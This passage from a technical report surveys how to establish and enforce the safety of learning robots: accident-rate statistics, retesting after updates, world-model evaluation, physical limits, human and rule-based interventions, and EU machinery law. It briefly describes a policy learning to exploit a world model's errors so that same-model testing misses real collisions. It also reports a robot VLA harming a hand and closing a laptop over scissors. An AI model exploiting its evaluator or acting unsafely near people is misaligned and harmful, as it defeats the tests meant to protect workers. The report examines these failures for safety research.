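A method that never collided in one SafeLIBERO scenario could therefore still collide there in one out of 18 episodes. After a single failure, engineers would need many more trials, about 4,700 in total, to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%.

Even an accident rate of 0.1% per episode may be far too high. An arm that runs 500 episodes a day would have an accident every two days on average. Showing that it has fewer than one a year would take about 550,000 trials without an accident.

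The trials must also be independent and resemble the robot's work. Twenty attempts with the same cup in the same place are closer to one trial than to 20 independent ones. If a hand enters the workspace in one episode in 100, 3,000 ordinary trials include only about 30 with a hand.

Engineers can test such a hazard in fewer trials by staging it, for example with a dummy hand. If 300 staged trials produce no accidents, the accident rate when a hand is present is at most about 1%. Since a hand is present in 1% of episodes, this hazard causes an accident in at most about 0.01% of all episodes. Ordinary testing would need 30,000 trials to show the same. But engineers must know how often hands appear to calculate this, and the result covers only a hazard that somebody thought to stage. Wang and colleagues also recommend targeted stress tests, provided researchers convert the results into realistic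 rates.

### Can an updated policy keep its record?

If a robot completes 3,000 clean trials and then updates its policy, its record covers only the old policy. The new one may behave differently, as when the arm took a faster route between the bins after an update.

A robot that updates its policy after every episode tests each policy only once. Because each policy grows out of the one before, a training run of 3,000 episodes without an accident counts as only one trial of the learning method. A run with a different random seed might have had an accident. The hardware tests used five seeds for SOOPER and three for SBSRL. Even if all of those runs had been free of accidents, the share of runs with an accident could still be as high as 45% for SOOPER and 63% for SBSRL, at 95% confidence.

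Some safety evidence can remain valid after a policy is updated. If a motor has a speed limit that no policy can override, engineers don't have to test the limit again. Evidence about a learned safety filter is less likely to remain valid, because the new policy may trigger mistakes in the filter that the old one never did. Limiting how much each action's probability may change also preserves some evidence, but the resulting bound becomes useless after a few updates, as the earlier calculation showed.

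Comparing the two policies on recorded episodes gives a better argument. Suppose both are deterministic, and engineers give the new policy the observations from the old policy's 3,000 clean episodes. In every episode where the new policy chooses the same action at every step, it would have moved the robot the same way and had the same clean result, so that episode counts as a trial of the new policy too.

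Suppose the policies disagree at some point in 30 episodes. Nobody knows how those episodes would have ended, and counting them all as failures raises the limit from 0.1% to about 1.4%. But the engineers now know which 30 situations to recreate on the robot. If the new policy passes them all, and the recreated scenes match the originals closely enough, the limit returns to 0.1%.

This works only if the workplace stays the same and the new policy did not train on the recordings. A policy that had trained on them would agree with them more often than with new episodes. With continuous motor commands, the two policies will almost never agree exactly, so engineers would also have to show that small differences are harmless.

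Parts of the system other than the policy also change. Wang and colleagues treat the tested system as a particular combination of model, policy, planner, monitor settings and controller, because a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of an unchanged filter. They recommend running the old and new versions on the same fixed scenes, newly discovered hazards and recorded data, with pass marks set in advance. This seems a sensible minimum, but they present it as a proposal rather than an established method. They found little direct evidence on how to recertify a world model that keeps changing.

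### Testing robots in generated video

Few laboratories can run 3,000 physical trials after each update, so running them in a world model is an attractive alternative. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests how well this works. The Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data. As in World-VLA-Loop, the VLA then chooses its actions based on generated images, which here show the views from four cameras.

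The team compared eight versions of a VLA on five tasks for a two-armed robot. They ran 80 combinations of scene and instruction, each in generated video and on the real robot. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the generated attempts had succeeded. The video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones, but they were lower than those the robot achieved.

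Next, the researchers edited the images to change the background or to add distracting objects or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They recreated the scenes physically and measured how well the model ranked these changes by difficulty, using the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

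Here $R_i$ is the real success rate under condition $i$. For each condition, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the model ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all conditions. For the version that did best on the ordinary tasks, the average was 0.06, so the mistakes involved conditions whose real success rates were fairly close, and the correlation was 0.86. Both figures are encouraging, but they are based on only four kinds of change.

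To test safety, the team generated scenes with a hazard that the VLA could avoid only by understanding both the image and the instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

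This is good evidence that generated video can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't show how often the robot is dangerous, because the report gives examples without a rate. The report also omits how many predicted dangers didn't occur in reality and how many real dangers the model missed. Contact is a particular concern because the team acknowledges that the model struggles with it, especially when objects are small. In one of the team's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one.

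A clean simulated record is weaker evidence of safety when the model misses more of the accidents that would really happen. If the model predicts half of them, 3,000 clean simulated trials put an upper limit of about 0.2% on the real accident rate. If it predicts only one in 20, the limit is 2%. To estimate the share it misses, engineers would need to compare its predictions with recordings of real accidents.

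Companies are already promoting simulated evaluation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that tests in the company's reconstructed simulations predict which policies do better on real robots and where they fail. Such predictions would help a team choose between two policies, but the better one could still be too dangerous to use.

### When the same model trains and tests the policy

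A policy trained in a world model may have learned to exploit that model's errors. Suppose the model omits a cable that hangs beside the bin. The fastest route in the model passes through the cable, so the policy learns that route. If engineers then test the policy in the same model, every trial repeats the wrong prediction. Running 3,000 trials instead of 20 reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it won't show that the real robot would hit the cable.

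A second world model trained on the same recordings would probably miss the cable too, just as the networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the value of a simulated test depends on how independent the evaluator is from the system it evaluates.

In *SafeDojo*, the VLA met the cost budget in the world model but still hit obstacles in the simulator, which shows why tests outside the world model matter. The simulator wasn't a fully independent test, though, because it had supplied every unsafe example used in training. If it represented a hazard wrongly, the error could affect both the training and the test, and only the 50 trials on real robots could have exposed it.

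The Gemini test has a milder version of this problem. Another Gemini model filtered the generated scenes for suitable hazards, so it may have discarded scenes whose dangers it failed to detect. People judged the videos, which removed one possible source of shared error, but they could judge only what the video model had generated.

To look for shared errors directly, Wang and colleagues propose scoring the same set of plans, from the same starting state, in the world model and in an independent reference. The reference could be a separate high-fidelity simulator or a controlled physical test. If the world model prefers plan $\hat\tau$ and the best feasible plan according to the reference is $\tau^*$, the loss from trusting the model is

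$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau),$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is a plan's value in the reference. They would also count the dangerous plans that the model calls safe. For safety this second number matters more, because a plan can score almost as well as the best one and still pass through the cable. The test also needs to include the plans that the trained policy prefers, since those are the ones most likely to depend on the model's mistakes.

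## What protects people and equipment while a robot learns?

All of these tests can miss a dangerous movement, so engineers also limit how much harm any movement can do. They set these limits outside the learned system, so updating the policy or the world model doesn't change them.

### Limits that hold for every policy

The arm in the braking example needs 10 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. From a quarter of that speed it needs only 6 millimetres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

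The arm's speed also determines how far away people have to stay. Suppose a laser scanner detects someone walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm starts to brake a tenth of a second later. If the arm was moving at 1 metre per second, it stops 0.3 seconds after the detection. In that time it moves 20 centimetres and the person moves 48, so the scanner has to detect people at least 68 centimetres from the arm. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed, 27 centimetres is enough. These distances hold for every policy, provided a separate controller enforces the speed limit and the braking.

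Low-level controllers can limit force in a similar way. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method for training robot arms with a person's help. Its controller is meant to be safe enough for the arm to explore with random actions. For tasks that involve contact, the controller acts like a spring between the gripper and its target position, and it limits the distance between them. With the earlier stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and an illustrative limit of 1 centimetre, the arm pushes steadily with at most 10 newtons, even if the policy outputs a position far inside the table. A fast collision can still exceed that force because the moving arm has momentum, and even 10 newtons is too much if the gripper is holding a knife.

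Limiting the target position doesn't suit every task. When Luo and colleagues had a robot flip an object in a pan, they let the policy command forces directly, so the limit didn't apply.

If no speed or force is acceptable near a person, engineers can put the robot behind a fence. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a locked gate wherever someone could reach the danger zone before the danger is over. It also requires the machine to stop, or be unable to start, if part of a protective device fails.

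### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An arm bolted to a table usually becomes safer when it stops. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall. A 50-kilogram robot releases about 390 joules when its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, while an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second.

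Locking the joints doesn't help either, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride topples like a statue. To come to rest, a walking robot has to put its foot far enough forward. In a standard simplified model, where the centre of mass stays at height $h$ and moves at speed $v$, the foot must land a distance

$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h = 0.9$ metres and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is 30 centimetres. If the robot's weight is directly above its standing foot and it delays the step by 0.2 seconds, it has to step 59 centimetres ahead of that foot instead. Stopping is therefore a control problem with a deadline.

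A lower speed limit makes this problem much easier. If the standing foot extends 10 centimetres in front of the centre of mass, the robot can stop without taking a step at speeds up to about 0.33 metres per second.

The European Union's Regulation allows a controlled stop. An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, which could include a step or a controlled crouch. An operational stop can leave the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. But the Regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid can sit down before its battery runs out, but it can't react to a broken power cable. If a requirement can't be met given the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

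While a robot is learning, the controller that stops it should not learn along with the policy. Like a humanoid's fallback policy, this controller also has to work from any posture the robot may be in. Until it can do so reliably, the robot needs either a frame and harness to catch it or enough empty space to fall in. Going limp, as the T1 did in the LIFT experiments, is acceptable only if the robot can't hit anyone as it falls.

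### A person who takes over

Physical limits make mistakes less harmful but don't prevent them. In HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot during training and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. HIL-SERL has no world model, and Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for model-free methods like this, so protection has to come from the operator and the low-level controller.

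Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A classifier, trained on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, gives a reward when the task is complete. The software keeps demonstrations in one memory and the robot's own experience in another, and draws equally from both for each training batch. It stores the person's corrections in both memories, so a few minutes of corrections strongly influence the policy.

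Luo and colleagues advise people who intervene during training to make short, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn that repeated long interventions that finish the task can make the value function overestimate the robot's chances of success and make training unstable. This is probably because the value function learns to predict success in states where the policy would fail without help.

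With this help, the arms learned to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a car dashboard, and each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six. The share of time steps under human control fell during training and eventually reached zero.

The corrections mattered more than extra demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on the dashboard task. Flipping an object in a pan worked just as well without corrections.

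Success, speed and intervention rate don't measure how much damage the operator prevented, so that is harder to judge. However, Luo and colleagues report that the computer started up after the robot had assembled its parts, and they take this as evidence that training had not damaged the delicate components.

Human supervisors can also be too slow to stop a fast-moving robot in time. If the operator needs a quarter of a second to react, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 35 centimetres before it stops. When a robot was trained to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers did not use human corrections because these would have been impractical.

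The training times also don't show all of the human work. After each attempt, the scene must return to its starting state, so Luo and colleagues either programmed the arm to reset it or had the operator do it by hand. If an attempt and its reset take 20 seconds, two hours of training require 360 resets. When a person does them, their hand is near the gripper 360 times, and the arm must not restart until the hand is gone. The European Union's Regulation generally requires a deliberate action to restart a machine after a stop, though in automatic mode it allows automatic restarts that don't lead to a hazardous situation.

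People also make mistakes. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy, and proposes a way to learn from them anyway. This may save the training, but it can't prevent a collision when the correction comes too late. Watching a robot learn for six hours also requires the kind of lengthy concentration that the Regulation tells designers to avoid in monitoring tasks.

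Another way to reduce the operator's burden is to limit how much the robot's behaviour changes. *Res-HIL* (2026) freezes a policy trained on demonstrations and learns only a correction to its actions. This should make the robot more predictable if the corrections are small, but the frozen policy must already be reasonably good. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method of this kind succeeded in 97% of pan flips but never inserted the memory card or fitted the dashboard.

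### Replacing the person with geometric rules

In July 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, presented AutoSERL, which replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. The demonstration is a path that keeps a safe distance from obstacles. During training, the software compares the gripper's position $p$ with a short window $W$ of points $d_i$ on that path, which moves forward as the attempt goes on. It intervenes if

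$$\min_{i \in W}\|p - d_i\| > 2 \text{ cm} \quad \text{and} \quad \angle(v_1, v_2) \le 90^\circ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the path near the gripper and $v_2$ points from the gripper to the nearest point in the window. The angle condition prevents the software from pulling the robot back to places it has already passed. An intervention moves the gripper to within half a centimetre of the chosen point, and the policy then takes over again.

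The robot can also get stuck while touching the object, for example with a plug jammed against the edge of its socket. If the gripper advances less than half a centimetre along the path in 20 steps, the software moves it back to a safe point and replays the recorded movement up to the point of stable contact.

Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software switches off all interventions for the rest of training. This helps the robot find movements better than the demonstrated ones. On a drawer-opening task, a version that never switched them off peaked after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. But the interventions also keep the arm away from obstacles, so the robot loses that protection while its policy is still changing.

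Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL and with SERL, the method without corrections that both build on. HIL-SERL and SERL each started with 20 demonstrations. The times are the minutes of training needed to succeed in 50 out of 50 tests:

| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | SERL's success in AutoSERL's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 6 | 8 | 20 of 50 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 | 0 of 50 |
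| Hang up a hanger | 48 | 33 | 0 of 50 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6 of 50 |
| Hang up a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0 of 50 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 of 50 |

This is good evidence that simple rules can replace most corrections on these tasks. However, the starting positions never varied in this comparison, so the 50 successes are weak evidence of how well the robot would handle new situations. In Luo and colleagues' USB task, where the connector could lie anywhere on the table, HIL-SERL needed 2.5 hours rather than six minutes. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 centimetres and kept the interventions on throughout training. AutoSERL again learned more reliably than SERL. AutoSERL still needs a person to label each attempt as a success or failure.

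The published curves show fewer automatic interventions as training went on. Until the rules were switched off, they kept the robot from wandering far from the demonstrated path or staying jammed against the object. They can also cause problems. When the researchers removed only the recovery rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the path guidance could lead the robot into positions close to failure and leave it there.

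The rules also depend on the gripper's position, not on camera images, so if someone puts a hand on the demonstrated path, the rules will guide the gripper towards it. The small workspace gives more protection here. In the plug task, the gripper's range was 6 by 6 by 17 centimetres, so it could not reach someone standing a metre away, though it could still reach a hand holding the socket.

### What the law requires of a machine that keeps learning

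The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers some of the robots in these experiments. The exclusion does not cover learning robots that a company sells to warehouses.

The Regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define it. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* suggests that even a model whose weights stay fixed after sale may count if it responds flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification, so it benefits from a broad reading, but the Regulation's wording doesn't rule it out.

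Stricter assessment procedures apply when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. They would cover a learned safety filter that keeps an arm away from people, but not a learned policy that only moves balls and runs behind a conventional speed limiter. This gives manufacturers a good reason to avoid using machine learning in the parts that protect people.

The ball-moving policy still has to meet general requirements:

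- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.

It is unclear how the last requirement applies to a neural network. If its weights count as settings, the manufacturer has to show that no update could be dangerous, which current methods can't do for a policy that uses camera images. If they don't count, the requirement protects settings such as speed limits but not the policy.

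The Regulation covers some changes that a machine learns after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from the way the machine is intended to evolve. For example, if the manufacturer intends an arm to find its own routes, the assessment should cover the possibility that it learns a route closer to a worker. The most practical way to do this is to assess the worst movement that the arm's speed, force and workspace limits allow.

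Changes that the manufacturer did not foresee count as a substantial modification if they create a new hazard or increase a risk, and if the machine then needs certain new protective measures. According to the recitals in the adopted text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the person who carries out the modification must then have the machine assessed again. This rule works when an engineer installs new software, but when the robot has learned the modification itself, it is harder to say who carried it out.

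The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July that took effect on 27 July, changes where the rules for AI in machines will come from. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead write them into the machinery rules, and the new provisions must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

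Manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to show that they meet such requirements. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standard under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI yet. So manufacturers have no recognised way to show that learning after sale is safe under either the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, or ISO 25785-1, a standard in development for robots that must balance actively. In the meantime, they may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act.

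If a robot hurts someone, investigators need to know whether it was learning, running a fixed policy or under remote control. An accident just after an update suggests that someone should have checked the update, whereas one under remote control may have nothing to do with learning. The European Union's Regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. Self-evolving machines must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. All machines must collect evidence of changes to their software, but it is unclear whether this includes weights that the robot has updated by itself. A manufacturer that wants to be able to explain an accident should record these weights too, along with every human intervention.
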